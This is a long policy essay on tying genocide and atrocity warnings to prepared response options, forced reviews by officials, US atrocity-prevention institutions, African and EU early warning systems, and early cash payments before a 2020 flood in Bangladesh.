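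The claim fits George and Holl's account of reluctant leaders, but the panel gave examples without testing it, and several of those examples are evidence against it. In 1971 the Nixon administration had repeated, detailed reports of atrocities by the Pakistani army in what is now Bangladesh. It could have condemned them publicly at almost no expense, and officials hardly needed a list of options to think of that. They kept quiet because they wanted Pakistan's help in improving relations with China.

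East Timor in 1999 is more encouraging. According to the panel, the threat alone of withholding loans and aid badly shook Indonesia's currency and helped spur its government to rein in the army. Yet the United States also worried about Indonesia's stability and wanted to support Australia, a close ally. The case doesn't show whether having an option made officials willing to act or whether officials who were already willing looked for an option. Leaders who already want to intervene usually tell their staff to find a way. A fair test would compare crises in which American interests were about equally strong but options had been prepared for only some.

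The panel had better evidence for a narrower point, that discussions of a response can be held up by the question of who will pay. It cited reports of this in discussions of jamming hate radio in Rwanda, lending helicopters to peacekeepers in Darfur and transporting mediators to Kenya. Officials in these cases knew what they might do, so a menu that gave the cost of each option but named no budget would have left them with the same argument.

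A list of options can also make it easier for leaders to do too little. The British officials who considered protecting civilians in Sudan had four options and chose the least ambitious. A leader who has chosen something from a list can claim to have responded, which is harder for one who has done nothing. Listing options probably helps most when leaders are undecided and see no acceptable first step, and is unlikely to sway those with a strong interest in staying out.

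### Which tools work

To rank the options, planners need some idea of how much good each would do, but the evidence is limited. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Foreword* and summary to its Tools for Atrocity Prevention project describe a review of nearly 400 research reports. The museum's staff found mixed results on the effectiveness of every tool reviewed and concluded that existing research doesn't clearly show what works.

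It is hard to measure how well these tools work, partly because governments don't choose them at random. Suppose governments send peacekeepers to the ten most dangerous crises and nobody to ten milder ones, and massacres follow in six of the dangerous crises and three of the milder ones. A simple comparison makes peacekeepers look harmful, even if massacres would have followed in nine of the dangerous crises without them. Researchers try to correct for this, but they have few cases, and those cases differ greatly.

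*Assessing the Anti-Atrocity Toolbox*, a World Peace Foundation review of the statistical research, notes that case studies have generally driven policy debates about these tools, and that people tend to cite only the examples that support their argument.

The amount of evidence also varies greatly from tool to tool. When the US Holocaust Memorial Museum added about 80 studies from 2021 and 2022, most concerned peace operations or mediation, which researchers had already examined at length. The museum's *What does recent research say about the effectiveness of atrocity prevention* reports relatively little research on diplomatic sanctions, security assistance, or "naming and shaming" (publicly condemning perpetrators). Elsewhere the museum notes large gaps in knowledge of what makes economic and targeted sanctions effective. Apart from mediation, the options a government could order within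 days are mostly the ones researchers know least about. In the Country X menu, the peacekeeping force has been studied far more than the asset freeze, but it is also the slowest and most expensive choice.

Even among the newer studies, the large majority look at effects on related outcomes such as human rights violations and armed conflict. A tool that reduces fighting between two armies might not protect civilians whom one of those armies intends to kill.

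The museum's staff found more agreement on the conditions under which tools succeed. They judged the evidence relatively strong that several kinds of tool do better when:

- the government using them is strongly committed;
- other countries support or coordinate the effort;
- it uses several tools at once;
- it shows no bias towards any group.

The evidence for acting early in a crisis was somewhat weaker. The 2023 update added the cooperation or consent of the country's own government, but the museum explained that this was probably because it had merged two categories it used to count separately. Most of the more specific conditions still rest on a single study.

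If tools work better together, as these findings suggest, planners should include packages in the menu, such as an asset freeze combined with mediation and help for refugees, and should note which other countries have agreed to take part. The finding on commitment is harder to use because governments may commit themselves most strongly where they expect to succeed, so commitment may accompany success without causing much of it.

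The museum warns against applying averages directly to a particular crisis, and against treating a lack of evidence as proof that a tool fails. For Country X, a planner could reasonably write that a large peacekeeping force has a better record than a small one, but would have almost no evidence for claiming that freezing assets would prevent 20 percent of the deaths. In the menu, the planner should give a wide range for the effect of an asset freeze and state which assumption would change the choice.

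### When a general list meets a particular country

Woocher objects to laws that compel action because responses must fit the actors in each crisis. The same objection applies to general menus of options. The handbook's long list of tools shows how poor entries get in. One is "exchange rate adjustment", which the Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute defined as a procedure for removing currency effects from data, but then recommended as a way to lower the value of Country X's currency. The handbook does not explain how Washington would do that. The list also includes port visits by warships, which are little use against a landlocked country.

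Under pressure, officials may work through such a list because it is there. They could condemn the raids in West Calen, ban the raiders from visiting the United States and recall the ambassador, and feel that they had responded. The travel ban would probably have little effect, since the raiders are Chim nomads who attack villages on the border and are unlikely to be planning a visit.

The speed of the violence can also make a tool unsuitable. The Genocide Prevention Task Force distinguished "rolling" genocide, which develops slowly, from "volcanic" genocide, which erupts quickly. Observer missions can establish facts and deter some violence in a rolling genocide, but they take too long to organise for a volcanic one. The Task Force also thought that remote autocracies with few ties to the world economy were generally harder to influence through diplomacy or economic pressure.

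Both groups anticipated the problem. The institute called its list a partial inventory, accepted that not every tool suits every case, and invited embassies to add their own. The Task Force wanted planners to tailor options to four groups of people: those ordering the violence, those carrying it out, the potential victims, and outsiders with influence. In Country X, an asset freeze might worry Noot ministers who keep money abroad. Stopping the Chim raiders might depend on cutting off the army's support. Calen villagers might need early warning of raids and safe routes out. Country Y might need help with refugees before it would agree to host foreign troops.

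A general list of response options is most useful for checking whether planners have forgotten something. The list they attach to a warning should be specific to the country and include an option only if they can say who would carry it out, whom it would affect and why those people would behave differently.

Thorough plans take work, and with some thirty countries on a list of those at risk, few will get one. The Task Force could not predict how many plans its proposed committee could complete in a year. If there were too many countries to cover, it proposed setting priorities partly by factors other than risk, such as how much influence the United States had. That is sensible, but it could leave some of the most dangerous places without a plan. A short menu of options for each country, revised every year, would at least keep the names, contacts and lead times current.

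### Who should attach the options

By long convention, American intelligence analysts describe what is happening and what may happen next, and leave recommendations to policy officials. An analyst who argues for sending peacekeepers has a stake in the danger being real, and readers who oppose sending them may start to doubt the forecast. Campaigners outside government run a similar risk when they warn of a massacre and call for a no-fly zone in the same report.

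However, a warning with no suggested response presents a problem without showing how to start addressing it. Sometimes readers ask for help, as British diplomats did at Nathaniel Raymond's first briefing on Darfur.

The best-known attempt to study warnings from the reader's side is the book *Warning about War*. Its opening chapter, *Conflict Warnings as Persuasion Attempts* (Meyer, De Franco and Otto, 2019), treats warning as persuasion and sets out a design that compares cases and follows them over time. Comparing cases matters because studying only famous failures, such as Rwanda, would not reveal what successful warnings had in common. Meyer suspected that earlier writers had exaggerated the quality of warnings and underestimated how hard it is for leaders to know whom to believe (King's College London, *When and why are warnings about violent conflict heeded?*, 2019).

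The study attributes a warning's success to a few factors, including the nature of the conflict, the political context, and the relationship between the person warning and the person being warned. If persuasion depends on the relationship between the two people, adding a recommendation will probably help some warners and hurt others. A desk officer in a foreign ministry risks little by recommending a response, because proposing policy is part of the job. An intelligence analyst who does the same may look partisan, and an aid worker may confirm a minister's suspicion that charities always want more intervention. This is an inference from the theory, and a direct test would have to give similar officials the same warning with and without a recommendation.

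Governments can separate analysis from policy advice by commissioning a document for each. Under the Genocide Prevention Task Force's proposal, the intelligence agencies would write an assessment of the country, including "potential points of leverage" over its leaders. A separate paper would then turn these into policy options for each stage of the crisis. Analysts could report, for example, that a minister's family keeps its savings in Paris without arguing that anyone should freeze them. But the second paper may come late or never, leaving officials with another warning that, like the old Atrocities Watchlist, isn't linked to any response options.

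The Peacekeeping and Stability Operations Institute preferred a joint team, which could include the State and Defense Departments, the Treasury and the CIA. Such a team can quickly discover that an option depends on a base nobody has secured, and its members will already know one another when a crisis comes. But they may also persuade one another to accept an assessment that suits the policy. In the handbook's sample plan for Country X, the State Department leads both on diplomacy and, with CIA support, on understanding the situation, so the people judging whether violence is getting worse would also be judging their own department's work. The institute asked teams to record dissenting opinions and pass them to decision-makers, which offers some protection if junior analysts are willing to disagree in writing.

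Attaching options in advance makes it possible to combine the two arrangements. A joint team can agree on a list of options for Country X when no forecast is in dispute. Later, analysts alone decide whether the evidence justifies level 2 or level 3, and they issue the warning with the options already agreed for that level. This gives the reader options to choose from without requiring the analysts to recommend any. The joint team can then meet to remove options that no longer fit.

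Analysts would still know which response each level triggers. An analyst who thinks putting troops on alert is foolish might be tempted to report level 2 when the evidence supports level 3, and a colleague who wants troops sent might overstate the level. Requiring each analyst to write down a probability before the group discusses the level would create a record to check later against events, though it would not remove the temptation.

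## Making a warning force a decision

Officials can have well-prepared response options and never meet to consider them. The Genocide Prevention Task Force therefore proposed in 2008 that officials be required to meet after some warnings. USIP's *Early Warning*, the chapter of the task force's report on assessing risks and triggering action, contains its proposals. Under Recommendation 2-5, the president's national security advisor would make a warning of genocide or mass atrocities an "automatic trigger" of policy review. Recommendation 2-4 would give officials a way around superiors who block a warning.

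### Three tiers of review

The duty the task force proposed grows with the severity and urgency of the warning, because the task force did not want "a single, all-or-nothing trigger". A new Atrocities Prevention Committee would do much of the work. Its members would be officials at about the rank of assistant secretary, who typically run a bureau within a department. The committee would sit below the Deputies Committee of the National Security Council (NSC), where the second-ranking officials of the national security departments meet. The warnings would come mainly from the Atrocities Watchlist, although few people read it.

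| Warning | Who must act | What must follow |
|---|---|---|
| A country appears on the Watchlist for the first time, returns to it, or stays at moderate concern | No body named | Steps such as collecting more information, consulting independent experts and preparing crisis prevention plans |
| Serious but less than acute, such as high concern on the Watchlist | Atrocities Prevention Committee | Deeper analysis of how the situation is developing, and crisis response plans |
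| Most acute, based on the Watchlist and a request by any committee member | Deputies Committee | A discussion of policy options |

Only the most acute warnings require senior officials to meet. If the deputies had to discuss 24 countries from each quarterly Watchlist, they would have 96 discussions a year, nearly two a week. The task force expected officials to ignore a trigger that went off so often. It also recognised that too high a threshold would delay the review until action was too late or too difficult.

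The proposal is less automatic than its name suggests, because the deputies' meeting depends partly on a committee member requesting it. Any one member can do so, which means a bureau that wants to protect its relations with a foreign government can't block the discussion. But an official who makes frequent requests will lose goodwill with the deputies.

The task force declined to prescribe what officials should do about a warning, because cases differ in significant ways and it found it hard to specify the right actions beforehand. It wanted a mechanism that "at least forces policymakers to consider the situation". Policymakers could then discount the warning or judge that the government was already doing enough, but the task force hoped they would find it much harder to avoid making a decision. This modest aim fits the panel's finding that some officials prefer their superiors not to know.

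### An alert channel for blocked reports

A review rule doesn't help if the warning never leaves the embassy. An ambassador might refuse to send Washington a junior diplomat's report that militias are collecting weapons. The task force proposed a "mass atrocities alert channel" for such cases, modelled on the State Department's dissent channel, which lets diplomats object to a policy without going through their superiors.

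An official in the field could use the channel if they judged that there was a significant near-term risk of massive atrocities or genocide and found the normal lines of reporting blocked. The message would go directly to the two co-chairs of the Atrocities Prevention Committee and to a senior official in the sender's agency. Washington would have to reply promptly to the concerns, and the committee would have to discuss the message immediately.

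The sender knows from the required reply that somebody has read the message, and the reply makes it hard for the recipient to claim later that nobody did. The required discussion lets one person in an embassy convene a committee in Washington. That is a lot of power for a junior official, and the task force meant the channel to be a rarely used last resort. The recommendation includes no protection for the sender's career, though a diplomat who bypasses an ambassador would want some.

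### The parts of a decision point

If officials are only required to discuss a country, they could wait a month, meet without any papers and ask for more analysis instead of deciding. A rule that reliably produces a decision has to specify who calls the meeting, how soon it happens, what participants read beforehand, which options they can choose from, what they must write down and when they will meet again. The table compares recommendation 2-5 with an invented rule for Country X, the fictional state in the army institute's handbook.

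| Part | Recommendation 2-5, most acute tier | Invented rule for Country X |
|---|---|---|
| Who calls the meeting | Any member of the Atrocities Prevention Committee can request it | A secretary, who must call it once analysts declare level 3 |
| Deadline | None | 48 hours |
| Papers | None named, though the committee should already have response plans | A short intelligence assessment, a list of current US programmes, and the option menu |
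| Choices | Any, including discounting the warning | One or more options, an alternative, or no action |
| Record of inaction | None | A signed note giving the reasons and the evidence that would change the decision |
| Next review | None | 14 days later, or sooner if the violence spreads |

The deadline should depend on how long the options take to carry out. In the earlier example, a fully prepared peacekeeping force arrived about two weeks before the killing started. If the deputies take three weeks to meet, the force arrives about a week after it starts.

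The best evidence on papers comes from the Atrocities Prevention Board, which President Obama set up in 2012, modelled on the committee the task force had proposed. In *Atrocity Prevention at the Crossroads*, Finkel (2014), who attended many of the board's meetings in its first year, thought it very useful that so many senior people regularly heard the same intelligence briefing. But they had no matching briefing on the programmes and policies the United States already had in place, which made it harder to identify possible responses.

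A good paper does not guarantee a decision either. *Atrocity Prevention Under the Obama Administration* (Pomper 2018) describes a Board meeting on Nigeria in the summer of 2012. Staff had written a thoughtful, detailed paper on the risks in three parts of the country, but the discussion barely got past setting out the issues. Pomper, who later chaired the Board, concluded that the Board did better when it had fairly straightforward decisions to make and no parallel group was already debating the country. A paper for a forced decision should therefore end with a question that people can answer in the meeting, such as whether to send five more specialists to the embassy this month.

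The handbook for Country X, which the US Department of Defense hosts online, includes separate formats for a policy advisory memorandum, an options decision briefing and a situation update. Keeping the decision briefing separate from the update is sensible, because officials who receive only an update can leave the meeting better informed without having decided anything.

The choices need some limits for the same reason. Asking for more information is often reasonable, but also the easiest way to put off a decision. The rule could allow one such request, with a deadline for the answer.

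A written record of inaction stops officials from claiming ignorance, but it may make them cautious about what they write, or encourage them to settle the matter by phone beforehand. Keeping the record secret for some years, but showing it to a congressional committee, might reduce this problem. An earlier American group, which the war crimes ambassador David Scheffer ran from 1998 to 2000, came close to keeping such a record. Finkel recalls that Scheffer summed up the consensus at the end of the group's better meetings, and that a memo with its recommendations then went to the secretary of state. Such a memo records what the group advised, but not whether the secretary refused or why.

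### Meetings set by calendar and by trigger

Scheffer's group and Obama's Board both met monthly. When meetings are regular, nobody has to declare a crisis to get one. Members also get to know one another and can discuss a country while the danger is still modest and a visit or a small grant might help.

But if a crisis begins at a random point in the month, officials wait about 15 days on average for the next monthly meeting. Pomper, summarising Samantha Power's book *A Problem from Hell*, says that 8,000 Tutsis were killed a day in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda. At that rate, about 120,000 people would die during the wait. Meeting time is also scarce. A committee that examined one country a month would need two years to get through a list of 24.

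A meeting called when a trigger is met can happen within hours, and officials are free the rest of the time. But someone has to decide that events have crossed the threshold. A slow deterioration may never clearly cross it, so with a trigger alone, officials could go years without reviewing a country.

The Board combined the two. It met monthly and could hold extra meetings in an emergency, while a working-level group below it generally met every week. Its handling of Burma in 2012 shows how this worked. That summer, violence in Rakhine state killed hundreds of Rohingya, a Muslim minority without citizenship. Advocacy groups pressed officials to take up the case, and the Board discussed it in July, although some State Department experts doubted how much the United States could do. The Board discussed it again in October, when the violence rose again.

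The October meeting had several things the Nigeria meeting lacked. The US ambassador joined by video. Obama was due to visit the following month, which gave both governments a reason to act before then. The Board assigned people to gather information on the atrocities. Members raised its concerns during planning for the trip, and Power negotiated eleven commitments with the Burmese government, including one on Rakhine. Obama then spoke publicly about the violence during his visit. Pomper admits that the government's later follow-through was weak and that Washington never obtained major reforms.

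No rule had required either Burma meeting. In July, outside groups prompted the meeting that a trigger would have required, and they might not have noticed a less publicised case. The president's trip served as a deadline, which suggests planners should look for dates that already matter to the other government, such as an election or a loan decision, and schedule a review before them.

The simplest way to combine the two kinds of meeting is to let a trigger bring a review forward but never push it back. Country X might be reviewed every six months, and also within 48 hours of a level 3 warning. A missed trigger would then delay a review by at most six months.

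### How far to bind officials in advance

An obligation to meet still lets officials do nothing, so a government could go further and fix the response itself in advance. For example, it could announce that it would freeze the foreign assets of any leader whose forces killed 1,000 civilians in a year. A leader who believed this would have a reason to hold back, which the prospect of a meeting in Washington might not provide. The freeze would also come quickly, because nobody would need to argue about it during the crisis.

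The rule will sometimes be wrong for the situation, as Woocher argued about any law that compels action. For example, if the killers are mutineers whom the leader is trying to stop, a freeze would weaken the person best placed to end the violence.

Perpetrators could also adjust to the threshold. A leader who would otherwise have killed 3,000 people might stop at 900, and the rule would save 2,100 lives. But a more cautious leader, who would have killed 200 for fear of an uncertain response, might now decide that 900 is safe and kill that many. Three such cautious leaders would cancel out the benefit from the first. Keeping the threshold secret would stop leaders from aiming just below it, but would also remove much of the deterrence.

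Officials have reasons to avoid declaring that events have crossed the threshold. Power found that US policymakers avoided the term "genocide" because they thought it would create a stronger moral, legal and political imperative to act. D. Wes Rist, a former State Department adviser, recalls in JURIST's *Reports of Atrocity Prevention’s Death Are Exaggerated* (2026) that colleagues joked about an "A-Word problem" because people in government resisted using "atrocity" for any situation that had not already become full-blown mass violence. Neither word obliged officials to take a specific step. They would have had a much stronger reason to avoid these words if using them had automatically frozen a friendly president's assets.

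A dispute over sanctions during the Obama administration involved a similar difficulty. Before the United States could create a sanctions programme for a new country, the president had to find that a national emergency existed with respect to that country. Such a finding could be politically damaging when Washington wanted good relations with the country, so some officials wanted a standing order covering perpetrators of atrocities anywhere. The Treasury thought the existing approach was sufficient. It also feared that a global order, even though it would only permit sanctions, would raise expectations of a constant stream of them that its staff could not handle.

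Leaving the declaration to independent analysts would shift some of the political pressure onto them.

A forced review largely avoids these problems because it commits nobody to a particular response. Its weakness is that officials can treat it as a formality. The Board's meeting on Syria in 2012 consumed "enormous amounts of staff time", in Pomper's words, and produced virtually nothing useful, because other senior officials were already discussing the war almost daily. The Board gave the Central African Republic early and prolonged attention, but Finkel reports that some insiders and charities still asked why Washington had apparently not engaged sooner. More meetings would not have solved two problems there: the United States had lacked a permanent diplomatic presence in the capital since December 2012, and some officials regarded the country as France's responsibility.

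The two cases suggest that a forced review is most useful when no senior group is already discussing a country and the government has some means of acting there. For the most prominent wars, it mostly duplicates existing work.

How tightly the rule binds officials should also depend on the response. Small steps, such as sending two more analysts to an embassy, could start automatically. Officials have no strong reason to avoid a declaration that leads only to this, and a militia leader would be unlikely to limit the killing to prevent it. For a somewhat larger step, such as paying for local mediators, work could begin after 72 hours unless a named official cancels it in writing, so that only inaction requires a decision. Decisions on sanctions and troops should still go through a forced review, where someone can consider the particular case. This arrangement gives up most of the deterrence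 that a public commitment to harsh measures might provide, but I don't expect that to be a great loss, since perpetrators already have good reason to doubt such commitments.

### What the United States adopted after 2008

The task force's ideas quickly entered government, partly because several of its participants took jobs there. The White House's *Presidential Study Directive on Mass Atrocities* (2011) ordered the creation of the Atrocities Prevention Board and a 100-day review of how it should work. Obama told the reviewers to identify "triggers for the development of atrocity prevention strategies", and any authority the Board should have to alert the president. The White House was clearly considering something like recommendation 2-5 at this stage.

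The review produced more than a hundred recommendations. The White House's *A Comprehensive Strategy and New Tools to Prevent and Respond to Atrocities*, an April 2012 fact sheet, announced the main results. The Board would meet at least monthly and when urgent situations arose. The deputies would review its work at least twice a year, and cabinet-level officials once a year. These reviews were scheduled by calendar to assess the Board's performance, whereas the task force had wanted the deputies to meet about a particular country when the warning was acute.

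The fact sheet also required departments to have alert channels. If a superior had blocked information about atrocities, officials could use these channels to send it to the Board without harm to their careers. This added the protection missing from recommendation 2-4, but the announcement did not mention a compulsory reply or an immediate discussion. Pomper lists the channels among a larger set of commitments that departments carried out unevenly.

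Some of those involved wanted a stronger Board. David Pressman, who held the new White House post on war crimes and atrocities, thought making it an ordinary committee below the deputies kept it from doing its most important job, visibly pushing senior policymakers into hard choices. Pomper replies that cabinet members and their deputies could not realistically have served as the Board themselves, and that a body working with secret information could hardly make its complaints public.

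In practice the Board worked through a calendar of countries that its staff drew up with the intelligence agencies, and departed from it when a crisis appeared. It generally did not take up countries that a group of equal or higher rank was already handling, including Syria, Libya and South Sudan.

The White House's *Executive Order 13729* (2016) put the Board's terms into a public order. It allowed the Board to "request that the Deputies convene" about a situation of concern, but did not oblige the deputies to agree. The order did attach two smaller consequences to a warning:

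- The State Department and USAID had to offer atrocity prevention training to all officers going to countries that the intelligence agencies judged to be at high or substantial risk.
- The intelligence agencies had to allocate resources so that they could collect more information on a country when the Board found an ongoing or acute risk and the deputies concurred, within existing priorities and available resources.

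These are close to the low-effort, automatic steps that suit a weak warning, though the deputies still had to approve the extra collection. The training requirement had a poor precedent, since Finkel had found two years earlier that the training recommended in the 2011 review was largely not happening.

None of these published documents required the deputies to discuss a country when it reached a given warning level. The Board's internal protocols could have gone further, but Pomper describes the Board choosing its cases through judgement and scheduling. The automatic review in recommendation 2-5 therefore seems never to have operated, so the American record can't show whether it would have worked. It shows only how a regular committee performed when it could request a higher-level meeting.

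### The Elie Wiesel Act and what remains in 2026

The Elie Wiesel Genocide and Atrocities Prevention Act of 2018, which became law in January 2019, gave some of this work a basis in statute. According to the New Lines Institute's summary, the Act declares prevention a core national security interest and requires training for foreign service officers and reports from the administration. The yearly report to Congress must cover ongoing atrocities, countries at risk and what the government is doing about them. Officials must therefore account for their work on a fixed date each year, but the Act does not oblige them to meet when a warning comes between reports.

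In 2019 the Trump administration replaced the Board with an Atrocity Early Warning Task Force. According to *What the White House and Congress Can Do* (D'Alessandra, 2025), the task force met regularly at the working level, so its participants had less authority than the Board's members. A coalition of charities, the Prevention and Protection Working Group (2020), asked the task force to create a formal process for monitoring risk and notifying others when it determined that risk had increased. This is a much weaker demand than a compulsory deputies' meeting, and the coalition still had to ask for it twelve years after the Genocide Prevention Task Force reported.

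The administration could meet the reporting duty on time with a report that contained little. The Quaker lobby group FCNL (2020), which coordinates the coalition, complained of the second report's "shocking brevity" and lack of critical information. FCNL was not a neutral judge, since it had campaigned for the law and had wanted more from the administration. The duty was also temporary. Ripon Advance reports that it was close to expiring when Congress passed and President Biden signed an extension.

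In 2025 the second Trump administration failed to submit the report due by 15 July, two former officials write in The Hill's *Trump is undermining his own law that prevents mass atrocities*. They add that nearly all the government's atrocity specialists had been dismissed, reassigned, pushed into retirement or put on leave. Former civil servants wrote a shadow report and presented it to congressional staff. The two officials had lost government jobs that spring, but other accounts support much of what they describe. D'Alessandra had reported in May that the administration had disbanded the working group that gathered intelligence on atrocities, effectively dissolved USAID and planned to abolish the State Department bureau that housed the task force's secretariat.

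By July 2026 that bureau no longer existed, according to Rist, who had worked there and co-wrote the article in The Hill. Ernesto Verdeja, writing for the Kroc Institute (2026), judges that Trump has dismantled most of the institutions and programmes the United States built for this purpose over 15 years. The law is still in force, and Nicole Widdersheim of Human Rights Watch argues in another Kroc Institute article that Congress needs to enforce it.

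D'Alessandra wants Congress to require the interagency task force to meet at the level of assistant secretary or higher at least twice a year. A president would find it harder to abolish a duty set by statute than one set by executive order. But the report that the administration failed to produce was also required by statute. A rule that forces officials to decide needs someone outside their chain of command who will notice when they don't and can penalize them, for example by withholding money or holding up an appointment.

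## What happened where warnings were tied to funded responses

Arguments over who would pay delayed several of the responses the Genocide Prevention Task Force studied. Some organisations have tried to settle that question before a crisis. In the Horn of Africa, a regional warning system has a fund for local peace projects. Aid agencies go further with floods and droughts. When a forecast passes an agreed threshold, they release money to families who may soon lose crops or animals.

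The evidence for the flood programmes is much better, because researchers can compare villages that got cash early with villages that got it late. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial on warnings of war.

### Four regional systems

IGAD, a bloc of East African governments, created its Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanism (CEWARN) in 2002. IGAD says CEWARN's mandate is to share information about conflicts that may turn violent, write scenarios and formulate response options. CEWARN's staff therefore propose what to do, which American intelligence analysts avoid by convention.

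CEWARN started with small conflicts. Farah lists cattle-rustling, clashes between herding communities, the spread of small arms and other local insecurity, often across borders. Governments had little reason to object, since reports of stolen cattle didn't threaten their hold on power. CEWARN's scope has since widened, and ACLED's *Conflict Early Warning and Response Mechanism* describes it as covering all human security problems in the region.

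Suppose a field monitor near the Kenya-Uganda border hears that young men are collecting guns for a raid. The monitor tells a national research institute, which analyses the report and passes it to the country's Conflict Early Warning and Response Unit. The unit can ask elders to negotiate or police to patrol a grazing route. A larger response, such as a regional peacekeeping force, would need several governments to agree.

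CEWARN's Rapid Response Fund pays for the local steps. The Better Evidence Project, a research programme at George Mason University, reports that the fund has supported peace talks between communities and water supplies for herders fighting over scarce water. CEWARN regards the first phase of the fund and the warning system as effectively a pilot. Uganda launched the second phase in April 2021 with money from Austria, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Union, according to CEWERU Uganda's *The IGAD/CEWARN Rapid Reponse Fund Phase 11 Implemented in Uganda*. This phase came with new operating procedures, and CEWARN opened the fund to national and community-based institutions.

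The other three systems watch for larger dangers, and their strongest responses need the approval of national governments.

| System | Who reports and analyses | Who can decide | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEWARN, Horn of Africa | Field monitors, research institutes, national units | National units for local steps, governments for anything larger | Rapid Response Fund for local projects |
| ECOWAS, West Africa | Field monitors, national centres, a regional situation room | The head of the ECOWAS Commission for mediation, a council of member states for troops | Regional levy on imports and a peace fund |
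| African Union | A situation room in Addis Ababa, linked to the regional systems | The head of the AU Commission for diplomacy, the 15-member Peace and Security Council for larger steps | Peace Fund with a crisis reserve |
| European Union | A statistical risk index, staff in Brussels and in EU delegations | Senior EU officials for aid and diplomacy, member states for sanctions and missions | General budget for rapid response |

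None of the four organisations appears to release a set sum when a warning reaches a set level. CEWARN comes closest, but somebody still has to propose a project and the fund's managers have to approve it. The other three have money for crises in general, and responses to a warning have to compete for it with every other crisis that year.

In the three African systems, the governments that must approve a strong response may be the ones the warning is about, or their allies. The EU has less of this problem because it mostly monitors non-member countries, but it needs those countries' cooperation for nearly any response short of sanctions.

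The EU's process is also slow by design. The index ranks countries by risk over the next few years, and staff choose some of them for closer study. Diplomats then work out preventive measures and discuss them with member states. This suits a country drifting towards violence better than one where militias have already put up roadblocks.

### What reviewers found

The OECD's *Preventing Violence, War and State Collapse* (2009) drew on published research and a survey of the agencies involved. It concluded that warning systems had evolved significantly but that the world was still "hardly in a position to avoid another genocide" like the one in Rwanda.

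Herbert Wulf and Tobias Debiel later compared several regional organisations in *Systemic Disconnects* (2015) to explain why these bodies fail to use the warning systems they have built. They thought the main weakness was the link between the analysts and the governments that make the decisions. If they are right, the regional bodies have much the same problem as the old Atrocities Watchlist in Washington, but theirs is harder because a dozen or more governments share the decision.

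A more favourable review of CEWARN, summarised by GSDRC, a research service for aid agencies, credits it with building a system where none existed before 2002 and with letting that system work differently in each of six countries. Civil society groups did much of the work, including coordinating contacts across borders. But CEWARN struggled to keep its various bodies funded, to report its findings back to the communities that had supplied the information, and to turn warnings into rapid responses. The fund may not solve the funding problem, because it too depends on a few foreign donors.

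Better Evidence Project goes much further and credits CEWARN with contributing to a significant reduction in armed conflict in the Horn. This is hard to accept without some comparison with what would have happened without CEWARN. Two of the region's worst wars in decades also broke out in member states, in Ethiopia's Tigray region from 2020 and in Sudan from 2023. CEWARN could still have prevented many cattle raids without affecting either war.

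More recent writing has not filled the gap. Monnier and colleagues observed in 2025 that warning systems often activate when a crisis is already imminent, which leaves de-escalation as the only option. They also cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that a dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries that have not yet had a conflict. That figure covers prevention in general, so a donor can't use it to decide whether to pay for a warning system, a response fund or something else, such as better courts.

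A more useful evaluation would record who received each warning that one system issued in a year, what they did, how long they took and what happened next. Nobody seems to have published such an evaluation for any of the four systems.

### The Gambia and Tigray

ECOWAS did act in The Gambia. President Yahya Jammeh lost an election on 1 December 2016, conceded, then rejected the result eight days later. West African presidents flew in to persuade him to leave, and ECOWAS prepared a military force in case they failed. On 19 January 2017 the winner, Adama Barrow, took the oath at the Gambian embassy in Senegal, and Senegalese-led troops crossed the border. Jammeh went into exile two days later.

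Jammeh had announced the danger on television, so no analyst had to interpret the warning. The circumstances were also unusually favourable. The Gambia is small, and Senegal, which borders it on every side except the coast, was willing to lead the force. Barrow wanted the troops, so ECOWAS had the consent of the man it recognised as president. The end of Jammeh's term gave everyone a deadline.

In Tigray, by contrast, a warning did not prevent war. Ethiopia's federal government and Tigray's leaders had been in open dispute for months when the International Crisis Group, a charity that analyses conflicts, published a warning on 30 October 2020. Fighting began within a week, and the war lasted two years. The African Union (AU) and CEWARN both have their headquarters in Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, so distance was unlikely to have been the obstacle. The AU appointed three former presidents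 as envoys that November. Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed received them but refused to negotiate with Tigray's leaders, and described the war as a law enforcement operation inside Ethiopia.

A fund would not have changed much in Tigray, because the envoys had enough money to travel but no way to make Abiy negotiate. In December 2020, during the war, the UN released $20 million because forecasters expected a drought in Ethiopia. The money paid for early help to more than 900,000 people, according to ALNAP, a network that studies humanitarian work. Governments can accept a drought forecast much more easily than a warning of war, because it doesn't imply that they did anything wrong.

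### A trigger, a plan and money in Bangladesh

The Ethiopian payment was an example of anticipatory action, which is humanitarian aid released in response to a forecast, with the trigger, plan and budget agreed beforehand. The trigger determines when to act, and the plan sets out who will receive what and who will deliver it. The money has to be committed in advance because a flood could arrive before an appeal to donors raised the funds.

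In 2020 the UN tried this along the Jamuna River in northern Bangladesh. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *The Importance of Being Early?*, describe a trigger with two stages:

- **Readiness, 4 July.** Forecasters gave a better than even chance that the river's flow would exceed a level it reaches about once in five years, and stay there for three days. This forecast looked ten days ahead. Staff of the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency, began phoning households to check their details.
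- **Activation, 11 July.** A five-day forecast put the water above 20.35 metres at one gauge, which is 85 centimetres over the government's danger level. This committed WFP to paying.

The first payments went out on 14 July. WFP sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks of a household's food spending, to each of 23,434 households through the mobile money service bKash. The money came from the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund and arrived, on average, seven days before the water peaked where the recipients lived. In the previous severe flood, in 2019, cash from the same fund arrived about 100 days after the peak.

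WFP had a list of 40,000 households and reached 38,000 by phone, but paid fewer than three in five of those on the list. In the rush, it had contracted only one payment company, bKash, so families got nothing if their bKash account was blocked or dormant, or if they didn't have one.

This gave Pople and colleagues a comparison group. Ten to twelve weeks after the transfer, they surveyed 6,803 households that WFP had selected for payment and 2,235 that it had excluded. The table gives some of the results. Its hunger figures come from a smaller survey after five months, which asked people to recall the flood.

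| Outcome | Without early cash | With early cash |
|---|---|---|
| Moved livestock to safety before the peak | 17% | 21% |
| Bought food before the peak | 38% | 42% |
| Lost goats, sheep or pigs | 31% | 28% |
| Children ate three meals the previous day | 80% | 84% |
| Life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Went a whole day without food during the flood | 29% | 11% |

Most of these effects are small, but the early cash covered only two weeks of food in a flood that lasted over a month. Adults' diets were no better at the first survey, and families borrowed about as much as before. After five months, the families without early cash had caught up on children's meals and life satisfaction, but adults in the families that received it were by then eating better.

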